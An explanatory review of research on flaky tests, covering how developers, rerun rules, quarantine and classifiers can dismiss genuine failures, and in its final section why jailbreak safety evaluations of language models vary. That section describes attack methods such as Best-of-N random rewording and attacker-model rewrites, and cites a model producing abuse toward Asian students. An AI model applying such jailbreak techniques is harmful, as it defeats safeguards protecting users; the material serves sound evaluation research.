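Five of the 14 participants recalled deliberately leaving flaky tests alone. Some had no time to repair a test that they still found useful. Others decided by how often the test failed, and one software architect thought a test with a very low failure rate was not really worth investigating. Ignoring rare failures is sensible if the test is at fault, because a rare false alarm wastes little time, but it can be a mistake if the product is at fault. Developers will rarely see a fault that appears once in 10,000 uses, but with a million uses a day it will occur about 100 times daily.

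Dismissal can also spread through a team. A vice-president at a cloud company recalled that flakiness caused little trouble when the team had five members and everyone knew which test was flaky. As the company grew, the original developers had to keep telling others that the test's failures were not real. Newcomers therefore learned to discount the test before they had any experience of it. If a later code change caused a genuine failure, the old explanation would still sound convincing.

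Three participants said that developers more readily introduce and accept new flaky tests when a suite already has many. One of them added that people may also accept lower test coverage and, in the worst case, write fewer tests. Another feared that developers would come to think they could release intermittent bugs without consequences. If so, the share of test failures that are genuine will keep falling, and ignoring failures will seem increasingly reasonable.

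Habchi and colleagues chose people with experience of flaky tests, and their prepared questions did not ask about bugs hidden by flakiness. Two of the 14 participants raised the subject, which shows that flakiness sometimes hides bugs, but not how common this is.

### How Mozilla sorts its failures

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, employs staff called sheriffs to decide which failures are intermittent. In *When Life Gives You Oranges* (2021), Lampel, Just and colleagues reported that sheriffs attributed 53% of all failures of Mozilla's automated jobs, most of which run tests, to intermittent problems. Across the 20 test suites studied, the share ranged from about 23% to 88%. If the recorded labels are correct, a sheriff could label every failure in the suite with the highest share intermittent, without reading any of them, and be right about seven times in eight.

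About one in ten of the supposedly intermittent cases that Eck and colleagues collected at Mozilla were permanent failures. This is the closest these studies come to measuring how often failures are mislabelled, but it does not measure how often developers dismiss genuine ones. A test can fail every time because the test itself is wrong, and a developer eventually dealt with every case in the sample. The sample excludes the cases that nobody reopened, which matter most here.

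Mozilla's *Sheriffing/How To/Intermittent bugs*, a guide to handling intermittent failures, gives an example of a new problem being recorded as an old one. One type of build began to fail with an error message already associated with a known intermittent problem, and the new failures were recorded under that problem's number. Sorting the records by build type showed that this type had been failing only since 3 August, while other jobs had produced similar messages before then. Developers quickly began to investigate once the new failures had their own report. The cause may have been in the build machinery rather than the browser, but a genuine browser fault with a familiar error message could be misfiled in the same way.

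### Crashes in Firefox

If developers dismiss genuine failures, some of the faults should reach users. In *The impact of failing, flaky, and high failure tests*, Rahman and Rigby (2018) looked for signs of this in Firefox's crash reports. They compared builds that passed every test with builds that had failing tests, and separated beta (trial) builds from production builds for the general public.

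Builds with all tests passing had a median of two crash reports. The medians for the other builds were far higher:

| Failures in the build | Beta | Production |
|---|---|---|
| At least one failing test | 508 | 291 |
| Flaky tests | 514 | 234 |
| Tests with a history of frequent failure | 585 | 780 |

The row for flaky tests is the most relevant, and its medians were close to those for failing tests in general. If flaky failures were only false alarms, and crash reports depended only on the bugs in a build, the medians should have been close to those for builds that passed every test. Many of the flaky failures may have come from real faults. Alternatively, something unrelated to the faults may have raised the number of crash reports for any build with a red result.

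The number of users is an obvious possible explanation. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 500 users of any build sends a crash report. A build with 1,000 users will then produce two reports and one with 250,000 will produce 500, even if both contain the same bugs. A median of two reports is very low for a popular browser, which suggests that the builds with perfect results may have had few users or been in use only briefly. A build meant for many people may also go through more tests, which gives it more chances to fail at least one.

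The size of the changes could have a similar effect. A build with a large, complicated change is more likely to fail a test and more likely to crash, possibly in a part of the browser that the failed test did not cover. To connect the failures to the crashes, a researcher would have to trace individual crashes back to the faults that the tests had detected.

Releasing a build with a failing test also does not prove that anyone dismissed the failure. Developers may have investigated it and decided that the fault was minor or the test was out of date. Rahman and Rigby concluded that ignoring test failures is "related to" a dramatic increase in crashes, and the medians do not support a stronger claim.

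For failing tests in general, the median was 43% lower in production than in beta, as one might expect if developers find and repair faults during the beta period. For tests that had often failed before, it was 33% higher. A difference in size between the beta and production audiences cannot easily explain these opposite changes, because it should affect both figures in the same direction. Developers may have stopped acting on the tests that failed most often, as the research on unreliable alarms would predict. But these tests may also cover the most fragile parts of the browser, where faults are hardest to repair before a release.

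### Signs that developers keep paying attention

Some evidence counts against the claim that developers dismiss genuine failures. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, respondents agreed least with the statement that flaky and genuine failures are hard to tell apart. Its average score was 1.76, slightly above the middle of the scale, and 1.70 among those who encountered flaky tests at least monthly. If developers can usually recognise flaky failures, they can ignore them without dismissing many genuine ones.

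How reassuring this is depends on whether developers can tell flaky failures from genuine ones as well as they believe. Developers who wrongly dismiss a failure are often not corrected, so they can become more confident without getting better at judging failures. The mislabelled cases at Mozilla came from staff whose job was to make this distinction.

Repair was also the second most common response to a flaky test in the same survey, averaging 2.41 (between "sometimes" and "often"), behind rerunning the build at 2.67. Among people who met flaky tests less than monthly, it was the most common response. These developers had evidently not given up on their tests. However, respondents were describing what they did after identifying a test as flaky, by which point they might already have mistaken a genuine failure for a flaky one. Repairing the test can even make matters worse. If a test fails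 because the product has become slow, giving the test longer to finish will make it pass while the product stays slow for users.

Developers seem to consider the consequences of missing a fault. Gruber and Fraser found that developers of software for a car's basic control units, which do things such as release airbags, saw flaky failures slightly less often than average but considered them a more serious problem (2.19 against 1.80 on a scale from 0 to 3). These ratings don't show how the developers responded to failures, but it would be surprising if they treated a failed test as casually as a team working on a game.

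Mozilla's guide for developers, *Understanding Treeherder Results*, warns that people sometimes assume a failure is intermittent when a change has really broken something. For every failure, it tells developers to use a tool that runs the failing tests ten times, and to investigate whatever still looks suspicious. An organisation that does this is still taking its test failures seriously, but it can miss a genuine failure if the check doesn't catch it.

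### What an experiment would need to measure

The surveys and interviews rely on self-reports, and the Firefox medians show only a correlation. None of these studies randomly assigned developers to a reliable or an unreliable test suite, so none can show that flaky tests cause people to dismiss genuine failures. The laboratory work on alarms did vary reliability in this way, but its participants were students monitoring a simulated chemical plant.

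An experiment with developers would not be hard to design. Researchers could plant known faults in a program, give one group a test suite with few false failures and another group a suite with many, and count how many faults each group investigated. Both groups would need other work at the same time, since people with nothing else to do may check every failure. A company could also plant harmless faults in its own code, without telling its engineers which failures were planted, and measure how many they dismissed, which surveys and crash reports cannot show.

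The same method would work for software that sorts failures for a team. The five main studies here appeared between 2018 and 2022 and concern human developers, so they do not show whether an AI coding agent would dismiss more or fewer genuine failures. An agent doesn't get tired of failed builds, but it may repeat people's mistakes if it learns from records in which they labelled real faults as flaky.

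## What reruns, quarantine and automatic classifiers hide

To avoid having developers judge every failed test, large teams usually rerun failed tests automatically, stop known flaky tests from blocking a release, or train a classifier to predict which failures are harmless. These methods spare developers many false alarms, but they also discard genuine failures before anyone has looked at them. A team that measures only the drop in false alarms will not notice the genuine failures it has missed.

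### What a rerun rule lets through

Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome, reruns a failed test up to five times, according to *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures* (Haben, Habchi and colleagues, 2023). If any rerun passes, the system records the test as flaky and the build can still pass. The build fails only if the test fails all six times. This is an all-of-*k* rule, under which a failure counts only if all *k* repeated runs fail.

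Haben and colleagues examined 10,000 consecutive Chromium builds from March to December 2022. Every build contained at least one test that failed and then passed when rerun, so without reruns all of them would have been marked as failed.

If a test fails with probability *q* on each run, and the runs are independent, it fails *k* times in a row with probability *q*ᵏ. A single rerun can therefore cut a test's false alarm rate from one in 1,000 to one in a million. In the earlier example of a suite with 1,000 such tests, one rerun would cut the share of falsely red builds from 63% to about 0.1%.

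By the same multiplication, reruns can hide a real bug that appears only sometimes. Suppose a change to the online shop makes it charge a customer twice when two requests arrive in a particular order, and the test for this fails in 30% of runs. The chance of six failures in a row is 0.3⁶, or about 0.07%, so the build goes red only about once in 1,400 builds. The table shows how the chance of a real bug turning the build red depends on how often it makes the test fail.

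| Test fails in | No rerun | One rerun | Five reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of runs | 10% | 1% | 0.0001% |
| 30% of runs | 30% | 9% | 0.07% |
| 50% of runs | 50% | 25% | 1.6% |
| 70% of runs | 70% | 49% | 12% |
| 90% of runs | 90% | 81% | 53% |

With five reruns, a bug has to make the test fail in about 89% of runs before the build is more likely to fail than pass. A jailbreak prompt that gets a harmful answer once in fifty tries would almost never block a release under this rule.

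For tests that rarely fail falsely, the first rerun removes nearly all the false alarms, and the other four mostly remove genuine failures. The rule also hides changes in how often a test fails at the first attempt. If that used to happen in 1 of every 100 builds and now happens in 30 of every 100, something has probably changed, but developers who see only the final result of each build will not find out.

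One Chromium test checks that the browser can print an oversized graphic without crashing. In one build it timed out after 31 seconds, then passed in 15 seconds when rerun, so the system recorded it as flaky. Developers traced the problem to a huge memory request that sometimes crashed the browser's graphics process. They might reasonably consider this a fault in the test or in the browser, but under the rerun rule the build passes either way.

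Developers also rerun builds by hand. Durieux, Le Goues and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical Study of Restarted and Flaky Builds on Travis CI*, followed 171,057 projects on a continuous-integration service from October to December 2019. Developers restarted 56,522 of 3.3 million builds (1.7%), and just under 5% of failed builds. The true number of restarts is higher, because the researchers could not detect those made within seconds. The median time to merge a proposed change was 48 hours when its build had been restarted and 16 hours otherwise. Restarts may not account for all of that difference, since they were more common in mature and complex projects, where merging could take longer anyway.

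Restarting a build on Travis CI also erased the record of the first run, so Durieux and colleagues had to save every build as it happened to find out which ones developers had restarted. If a real but intermittent bug made a build fail and the restart passed, the project's history showed only the pass.

### When repeated runs are not independent

The arithmetic above assumes that each rerun is independent of the others. Lam, Winter and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption in *Understanding Reproducibility and Characteristics of Flaky Tests Through Test Reruns*. They ran the test suites of 44 open-source Java modules 4,000 times each, which took about 90 days of computing time, and found 107 flaky tests. The median failure rate of these tests was below 0.5%.

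They then ran each of the 107 tests another 4,000 times on its own, as a developer might after a failure. Only 50 both passed and failed. Four failed every time, and the other 53 passed all 4,000 runs. For about half of these tests, a developer learns almost nothing from a pass in isolation about why the test failed in the full suite. If the product has a bug that appears only after certain earlier operations, such as a cache left in a bad state, the test will pass alone every time and the developer will wrongly conclude that the failure was a fluke.

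A test can also fail more often when it is run alone. Two tests of a search library failed in under 1% of full-suite runs but in 59% and 68% of isolated runs. In the full suite, they could reuse threads that an earlier test had created, but when run alone they had to create their own, which often took longer than the tests allowed.

Lam and colleagues also counted how many times in a row each test failed. About 88% of the tests never failed more than five times in a row, so they recommend at most five reruns instead of the ten that Google had reported using. Most of the remaining tests would have needed far more than ten reruns. In one project, three tests each reserved a network port on every run and never released it. Only 152 ports were available, so all three tests failed every time from the 52nd round onwards. More reruns on the same machine could not have helped, but the tests would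 have passed at once on a fresh machine.

Immediate reruns can be much less effective than the 88% suggests. *230,439 Test Failures Later* (Alshammari, Ammann and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier study in which the rerun feature of Maven, a common tool for building Java programs, identified only 23% of flaky failures. The rest kept failing when rerun, so they looked genuine.

Dependence between runs can also help expose a real bug. Suppose the shop's double charge happens every time on 30% of machines and never on the others. If the system repeats the test on the same machine, the build will fail in 30% of cases instead of 0.07%. How much a rerun rule hides therefore depends on what makes the bug intermittent, which the team usually doesn't know when the test fails.

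### What a team loses by quarantining tests

When a flaky test is quarantined, it may still run, but its failures can no longer block a release. Suppose that 20 tests in a suite of 1,000 each fail falsely and independently in 5% of runs, and the rest never do. About 64% of builds will then have at least one false failure. Quarantine is attractive because moving those 20 tests removes all the false alarms and leaves the other 98% of tests able to block a release.

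The product may later break in a way that only a quarantined test would catch. For example, the shop's refund test might be in quarantine because the bank's practice server is often slow. If a later change sends refunds to the wrong card, the test will fail on every run, but the release will still go ahead.

Quarantine also removes much of the reason to repair a test, because its failures no longer block anyone's work. Luo and colleagues found that repairs took more than a year on average even for flaky tests in general. A team can limit the time a test spends in quarantine by giving it an owner and a date by which to repair or delete it. The team can also keep monitoring the results. If a test normally fails 5% of the time, six failures in a row would happen by chance about once in 64 million sets of six runs, so such a streak deserves attention even if the test is in quarantine.

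Companies can also choose how many tests to quarantine. At GitHub, about a quarter of the tests in the main code base had shown flaky failures on three or more branches (parallel copies of the code) within two years. Most of these tests had failed fewer than ten times, and only 0.4% had failed 100 times or more, so the company concentrated on that 0.4% rather than quarantining them all.

The Chromium data give some idea of what a stricter policy would lose. Of the 23,374 tests that were flaky in at least one build, 897 (3.8%) also failed all six runs in some other build, which Haben and colleagues treated as a sign of a real fault. Among tests that never flaked, 0.8% failed this way, so a flaky test was about five times as likely to detect an apparent fault. This may be because flaky tests tend to exercise more of the product, as Listfield's figures for large and small tests at Google suggest.

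The Chromium sample had 2,415 red builds. In 1,766 of them (73%), every test that failed all six runs had been flaky in other builds. If Chromium had quarantined every test that ever flaked, those 1,766 builds would have been green.

However, the 73% probably overstates the loss. A very flaky test will sometimes fail six times in a row by chance. Two tests that each failed falsely in 70% of runs would turn 22% of builds red this way, and the 1,766 builds are only 18% of the total. Several red builds in a row may also come from one unrepaired fault. In an earlier study of Chromium, *Discerning Legitimate Failures From False Alerts* (Haben, Habchi and colleagues, 2021), largely the same researchers suspected that some persistent failures of recently flaky tests were false alarms that the reruns had failed to expose, and they removed the most doubtful ones from their data. Two years later, they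 took such failures as evidence that flaky tests find faults. Each explanation is probably right for some of the tests, but nobody has checked the individual failures to find out how many.

A company could try to measure how often its own quarantine hides real faults. Microsoft has an internal tool that suppresses failures from known flaky tests, but Alshammari and colleagues point out that the published account does not evaluate how often the tool suppresses a failure that developers should have investigated.

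### A classifier with 99.2% precision

Google has reported using between 2% and 16% of its computing resources to rerun flaky tests, according to Haben and colleagues. Researchers have therefore trained classifiers to identify flaky tests without rerunning them. One popular type counts the words in a test's code. A test that contains many words such as "wait", for example, may depend on a slow operation and be more likely to flake.

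Earlier evaluations found such classifiers more than 95% accurate, but they mostly tested whether a classifier could tell flaky tests from reliable ones. In their 2023 study, Haben and colleagues asked what would happen if Chromium developers used such a classifier to decide which failures to ignore. They trained it on the first 8,000 of their 10,000 builds and tested it on the last 2,000, because a real team would have only past builds to learn from. The 10,000 builds contained more than 1.8 million test failures.

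The last 2,000 builds contained 217,503 flaky failures and 2,320 that persisted through every rerun, which the researchers counted as genuine. The classifier labelled 215,068 of the flaky failures correctly, but it also labelled 1,768 of the genuine failures (76.2%) as flaky.

The classifier's precision, the share of failures labelled flaky that were flaky, was still 99.2%, because flaky failures outnumbered genuine ones by 94 to 1. A program that labelled every failure flaky would have had a precision of 98.9% while missing every genuine failure. Precision is therefore a poor measure of how many real faults a team would miss, and researchers who report it should also report the share of genuine failures that the classifier dismisses.

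The 1,768 missed failures have two explanations. In 1,305 cases (56.2% of all the genuine failures), the test had no record of flakiness in the training data, and the classifier wrongly labelled it flaky. In the other 463 cases (20%), the test did have such a record, so the classifier was right that the test was flaky, but this particular failure was genuine. A more accurate classifier could avoid the 1,305 errors but not the 463, because it gives one label to the whole test and the same test produces both flaky and genuine failures.

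The 76% is the share of failures missed, although the researchers describe it as the share of regression faults missed. One fault can make many tests fail, and in one build 579 tests failed persistently. Developers may find a fault if they see even one of its failures, so the share of faults missed could be lower than 76%. It could also be higher, if the classifier hides every failure from many faults that each cause only a few.

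The labels also miss intermittent product bugs, the faults that matter most for this subject. Haben and colleagues called a failure genuine only if the test failed on every rerun, so they labelled a real bug that appears in 30% of runs as flaky nearly every time, and scored the classifier as correct when it dismissed one. If only 1% of the 217,503 supposedly flaky failures came from such bugs, there would be about 2,200 more genuine failures, almost doubling the total. The share could well be larger, since studies of repaired flaky tests traced between 6% and 22% of cases to the product.

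### Judging each failure separately

Haben and colleagues then trained the classifier on individual failures instead of tests. One version still used only the words in the test's code, while another also used how long the run took and how often the test had recently flaked. The table compares the results. Its last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

| Classifier | Genuine failures missed | Flaky failures left to read | Genuine share of what is left |
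|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 217,503 | 1% |
| Trained on tests | 76% | 2,435 | 18% |
| Trained on failures | 20% | about 18,900 | 9% |
| Trained on failures, with run time and history | 42% | about 2,800 | 32% |

The last version had the best overall score, 0.42 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The version with words alone scored 0.25 but missed half as many genuine failures. To catch the extra 510 or so, developers would have to read about 16,600 more failures, or about 33 for each extra genuine failure caught. That is worthwhile only if a missed fault does more harm than 33 unnecessary investigations. The overall score cannot settle this because it does not measure harm. Haben and colleagues thought none of the versions was good enough for Chromium to use.

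In their 2021 study, the researchers had reported higher scores, up to 0.95 on the same scale. That classifier used more information, including error messages, but they had also split the failures at random between training and evaluation. The same problem often recurs in neighbouring builds, so the classifier could train on failures almost identical to those it was tested on. In 2023 they found that splitting the data this way greatly inflates measured performance.

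In a study of 22 open-source Java projects, Alshammari and colleagues compared each new failure with earlier ones, because engineers often recognise a flaky failure from its error message. They had 80,530 flaky failures from 498 tests and created 149,909 genuine failures of the same tests by planting small faults in the code.

The simplest method checked for an exact match in the type of error and the steps that led to it. It mislabelled 5.7% of genuine failures as flaky and correctly labelled fewer than half of the flaky ones. The results varied greatly by project. The method mislabelled none of the 4,364 genuine failures in WildFly, which runs web applications, but 48% of those in the Java library Java-WebSocket.

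The method worked better when errors were specific. It could usually recognise flaky tests in the projects where they reported that they could not find a computer on the network. It did much worse when a test reported only an unexpected result, because a bug and a delay can both produce that message. Even specific errors did not always indicate flakiness, since in three other projects the failure to find a computer on the network appeared only when the code had a planted fault. Developers and the software can both classify failures more reliably if tests report what went wrong in more detail.

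A method that gave more weight to unusual words in the error report did much better. It mislabelled only about 1% of the genuine failures and recognised nearly 99% of the flaky ones. But it used line numbers, and all the failures came from a single version of each program. The method might do worse in a live project, where line numbers change whenever someone adds or removes code above them.

The planted faults were also unusually easy to recognise as genuine, because Alshammari and colleagues kept only those that made the test fail in all 20 confirmation runs. A fault that makes a test fail 90% of the time would pass that check only about 12% of the time. As in the Chromium study, the data therefore contain few of the intermittent faults that people are most likely to mistake for flakiness.

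At Mozilla, Lampel and colleagues used the human sheriffs' judgements as labels, which avoids this problem but passes on any mistakes the sheriffs made. Their classifier used information such as running time and processor load to predict whether a failed job was intermittent. Its average precision was 73%, and they considered it good enough for full automation in some test suites, where precision reached 100%. Of the three suites with that score, two had no genuine failures in the evaluation data, so the classifier could not have dismissed one. The third had 15, and a classifier that dismissed one genuine failure in ten would get all 15 right about a fifth of the time. In the suite with the most runs, precision was only 41%, and the published figures imply that the classifier labelled about two-thirds of the genuine failures intermittent.

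Apple reported a much better result. According to Haben and colleagues, its engineers scored tests by how often and how unpredictably their results switched between pass and fail. They reduced flakiness by 44% and lost less than 1% of their ability to detect faults. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Chromium study, because the two groups used their tools differently. The Chromium classifier labelled nearly 99% of flaky failures, while Apple removed less than half of its flakiness. A team that acts only on the worst tests can avoid many false alarms at little risk, particularly if a few tests cause most of them, as at GitHub. Apple's engineers also used the scores to find and repair causes of flakiness, which removes false alarms without dismissing any failures. They may still have underestimated the loss in fault detection if they, too, counted only faults that made a test fail every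 time.

### Flaky tests that fail together

Many flaky tests share a cause, so repairing them takes less work than fixing each one separately. *Systemic Flakiness* analysed 810 flaky tests from 22 Java projects, using 10,000 runs of each project's test suite. The researchers measured the distance between two tests as the fraction of runs in which only one failed, out of all runs in which at least one failed. If one test fails in three runs, and another fails in those three and two more, the distance is 2/5, or 0.4. Tests that always fail together have a distance of 0.

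Grouping the tests by this distance put 606 of them, or 75%, into 45 clusters with an average of 13.5 tests each. Twelve of the 22 projects had no clusters, while one project had a single cluster of 113 tests. In Apache Ambari, which manages groups of servers, two login tests failed in exactly the same eight runs out of 10,000, each time because another computer refused the connection. Network trouble contributed to 25 of the 45 clusters and unreliable outside software or services to 14.

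Shared causes like these make reruns less independent. The study looked at tests that failed in the same run and did not measure what happened when someone immediately reran them. But a network problem that brings down 113 tests at once may well persist when they are rerun a few seconds later. Suppose such an outage affects one build in 1,000 and lasts through all five reruns half the time. About one build in 2,000 will then fail falsely. If the runs were independent, a test that failed once in 1,000 runs would fail the first run and all five reruns in only one build in a billion billion. Waiting before the rerun, or moving it to another machine, makes it more independent but delays the developer.

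An outage can also hide a genuine failure in the same build. A developer who finds 114 failed tests and recognises the network error in the first few may rerun them all without noticing that one failed for another reason. Software that sorts failures by error message could help by separating that failure from the rest.

Clustering could reduce the number of repairs needed. If one repair fixed each cluster, 45 repairs would fix 606 tests. The 204 tests outside any cluster would each need their own, for a total of 249 repairs instead of 810. This estimate is optimistic, because some clusters had more than one cause, and the researchers, who did not know the projects well, could not suggest a repair for 14 clusters.

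The most common suggestion, made for 20 clusters, was to check that an outside resource is available before using it, for example by confirming that a server is running. Developers need to decide what the test should do if the check fails. Waiting for the server is usually harmless, but skipping the test is riskier because a faulty code change may have taken the server down.

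## Why the same jailbreak test gives different results

A team can send a language model the same harmful request twice and get a refusal the first time and a full answer the second. Sometimes the difference comes from the model's randomness, which will also affect its users. It can also come from the attack, the computers that run the model, or an update the team doesn't know about. The judge that scores the answers then adds its own errors to these differences.

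### Attacks that search at random

Many attacks have no fixed wording. One called Best-of-N makes random changes to a harmful request, such as switching letters to capitals, until one version gets a harmful answer. Other attacks have a second language model rewrite the request after each refusal. Rerunning such an attack with a new seed produces different prompts, so the attack success rate can change even if the model under test does not.

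Searching for a jailbreak also tends to select prompts that worked by chance. Suppose an attack tries 100 versions of a request, and each has a 5% chance of getting a harmful answer. At least one will succeed in 99.4% of searches. If the team saves the version that worked and tries it again the next day, the model will refuse 95% of the time, so a genuine failure will look like a fluke.

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), researchers at the chipmaker Qualcomm, ran four attacks on five open models, each with five seeds. For most combinations of attack, model and judge, the success rate differed between seeds by at most 20 percentage points, though for one group it differed by 50. These figures are hard to interpret because the researchers mention a set of only 10 prompts, where one changed result moves the success rate by 10 points, yet calculate their margins of error as if they had 1,000.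 The judge's labels were also partly random. The results show that the seed can affect the success rate, but not how large the effect would be in a large suite.

The same researchers tried a stricter search that kept a prompt only after ten harmful labels in a row instead of one. The share of prompts that passed ten further checks rose by 12 to 30 percentage points. The stricter search is useful for building a set of dependable attacks, but like any rule that requires a harmful label every time, it discards failures that occur only occasionally.

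A team can remove the search's randomness by saving a set of prompts and using it to test every version of the model. This makes comparisons fairer, but the prompts become outdated, and a developer may have trained the new version to refuse those exact prompts. A fresh search can find new weaknesses, but then it is harder to tell whether a change in the success rate came from the model or the search.

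### The text around the request

Before a prompt reaches the model, software wraps it in a chat template, which marks where the user's words begin and end. The software may also add a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the user normally does not see. The model responds to all this text together, so updating the testing software can change the results even if the model stays the same.

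*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), a public benchmark of 100 harmful requests, fixed the system prompt, the sampling method and the way software splits text into tokens for everyone who used it, because changes to these settings could make results vary widely.

Fixed settings make results repeatable, but they don't necessarily make comparisons between models fair. The benchmark's system prompt for Llama 2 told the model to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content. Its system prompt for Vicuna, another open model, asked for helpful, detailed and polite answers and did not mention safety. One attack succeeded on 69% of requests with Vicuna and none with Llama 2. Training probably explains most of that gap, but the different system prompts may have contributed.

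The limit on answer length can also change the result. JailbreakBench stopped each answer after 150 tokens by default, or roughly 100 words. If a model gives a long warning before the harmful instructions, a short limit can cut the answer off before the instructions begin, so the judge evaluates only the warning.

### How temperature changes the odds

Temperature changes the probabilities of the possible next tokens before the software draws one. If a token has probability *p* at temperature 1, its probability at temperature *T* is proportional to *p* to the power 1/*T*. Lowering the temperature therefore makes likely tokens more likely and unlikely ones less likely.

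Suppose that at temperature 1 a model starts its answer with a refusal 98% of the time and with "Sure" the other 2%. At temperature 0.7, "Sure" comes up about once in 260 tries, and at 0.5 about once in 2,400. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token (greedy decoding), so "Sure" never comes up. A real answer depends on many tokens, but the same arithmetic applies at each step.

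Testing at temperature 0 can hide a common failure. If a model has a 55% chance of refusing and a 45% chance of answering "Sure", a test at temperature 0 will produce the refusal every time, while users at temperature 1 will get "Sure" nearly half the time. If the percentages were swapped, the test would fail on every run and overstate the problem.

Fixing the seed has a similar drawback. A suite that uses the same seed every night will mostly repeat the same random draws, so a prompt that passed on Monday will probably pass all week. The test looks stable, but the team has mostly been checking the same answer again.

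A model can give very different answers to the same request. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model answered a request for abuse aimed at Asian students twice, both times at temperature 0.7. The model told the user to be ashamed in one answer and called the students enemies and a danger to the nation in the other.

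### Why answers still vary at temperature zero

Greedy decoding involves no random draw, but it often gives different answers to the same prompt because of how computers add numbers.

Computers store most of the numbers in a language model with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps only three significant figures can get two different totals for 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds the 4s to 1,000 one at a time, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000 each time and ends at 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds up to 1,010.

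The order of the additions depends mainly on how busy the server is, according to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. A server saves time by processing several users' requests together in a batch. When the batch is large, each processor core can add up the numbers for one request from start to finish. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split one long sum among several cores and combine the parts afterwards. This changes the rounding, which very slightly shifts the model's scores for the possible next tokens.

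The shift usually makes no difference, but if two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one ranks higher. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) illustrates this with a model that picks "eggs" on one run and "butter" on another, after which the rest of the text can differ too. In a jailbreak test, the near tie could be between a word that begins a refusal and one that begins a harmful answer.

Thinking Machines Lab argues that the unpredictable order in which the cores finish their work rarely matters when a language model writes an answer, although many people blame it for the differing results. A test program that multiplied the same two grids of numbers 1,000 times got the same result every time. But when a second program calculated one row on its own instead of with 2,047 others, the result for that row changed. A server given exactly the same batch would therefore repeat its answers, but one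 user cannot control what other users send.

This also makes a failure harder to investigate, because an engineer who reruns a single failed prompt changes the batch and may not get the original answer back, even with every visible setting the same. Lam and colleagues found a similar problem in software testing, where about half of their flaky tests never failed when run alone.

Hardware also affects results. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared greedy answers across 12 combinations of batch size, graphics processor (GPU) type and number of GPUs. Accuracy on competition maths problems varied by up to 9%, and answer length by up to 9,000 tokens, according to a summary in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026). Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer,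 diverged within about the first 100 tokens on nearly every problem. The 9% figure doesn't carry over to refusals because these were maths tests, but small differences can grow over a long chain of working.

Engineers can remove most of this variation by storing the numbers with more digits, but this takes more memory and time. Thinking Machines Lab instead wrote versions of the main calculations that always add numbers in the same order. These versions slow down matrix multiplication, which is most of the work, by about 20%, and they guarantee identical answers only on the same type of GPU.

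Customers of commercial models cannot make such changes themselves. Monteuuis and colleagues sent each of 20 harmless prompts ten times to two Anthropic models at temperature 0. Answers matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% of the time for the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6. Two answers can differ by a comma and be equally safe, so these figures don't show how often a refusal would turn into a harmful answer.

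### How often the label changes

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) directly measured changes in the safety label. Larsen tested four open models, each with between 7 and 12 billion parameters, on 876 harmful requests from two public collections. Each model answered every request 20 times, using five seeds at each of four temperatures, for a total of 70,080 answers. A judge model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each answer as a refusal, a partial answer with warnings, or full compliance.

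Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got more than one label across the 20 runs, and 5% to 12% did so even among the five runs at temperature 0 (see table).

| Model | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 | All 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
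| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% |

The share of requests counted as changed grows with the number of runs, because a request counts even if 19 labels agree and one differs. If every run had a 5% chance of an unusual label, about 64% of requests would show at least one within 20 runs. The chance that a single rerun gives a different label is much lower than the shares in the last column.

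Larsen's Safety Stability Index takes account of how many runs disagree. For each request, it is the number of runs with the most common label divided by the total number of runs:

*S* = max(*n*₁, *n*₂, *n*₃) / *N*,

where *n*₁, *n*₂ and *n*₃ count the refusals, partial answers and full answers, and *N* is 20. One request for copyrighted material got 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full ones, so its index is 11/20, or 0.55. Larsen called a request unstable if its index was below 0.8, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 labels agreed. By that standard, 7% to 12% of requests were unstable.

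For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen also calculated how often a single run matched the most common label from many runs. It matched 92.5% of the time across all temperatures, 98.7% at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. These results used a different judge, Llama 3.1 70B. The 92.5% is the same as the average stability index, which is the chance that a randomly chosen run has the most common label. With Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge, it would be 94.4%.

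Larsen treats the most common label as the correct one, which is a questionable choice for a safety test. If a model refuses a request 13 times and complies 7 times, the majority label is "refusal". A run in which the model complies then counts as an error, even though the model complies in about a third of runs.

Much of the instability came from requests that people might also disagree about. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and found that 112 about copyrighted text had an average index of 0.568, compared with 0.990 for 15 about self-harm. The category figures are rough, since three categories together contain more unstable requests than the study reports for any one model. But the contrast is large enough to suggest that a test suite about bomb-making would give more consistent results than one about song lyrics.

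The share of requests that change label also depends on how a team treats partial answers. Across the four models, that share averaged 24.9% under the three-way system, 17.8% when partial answers counted as harmful, and 11.4% when they counted as safe.

The judge caused some of the variation. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 gave identical text in all five runs for 154 requests, but the judge gave mixed labels to the answers for 9 of them. The judge therefore caused at least 9 of that model's 81 label changes at temperature 0. For Llama 3.1 8B, the judge was inconsistent on only 1 of 643 such requests. It probably caused more label changes than this for both models, because the check covers only answers that matched exactly.

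Most differences in wording did not change the label. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5's text varied for 82% of requests, but the label changed for only 9%. A team that measures flakiness by text alone will greatly overestimate it, so it should compare labels as well.

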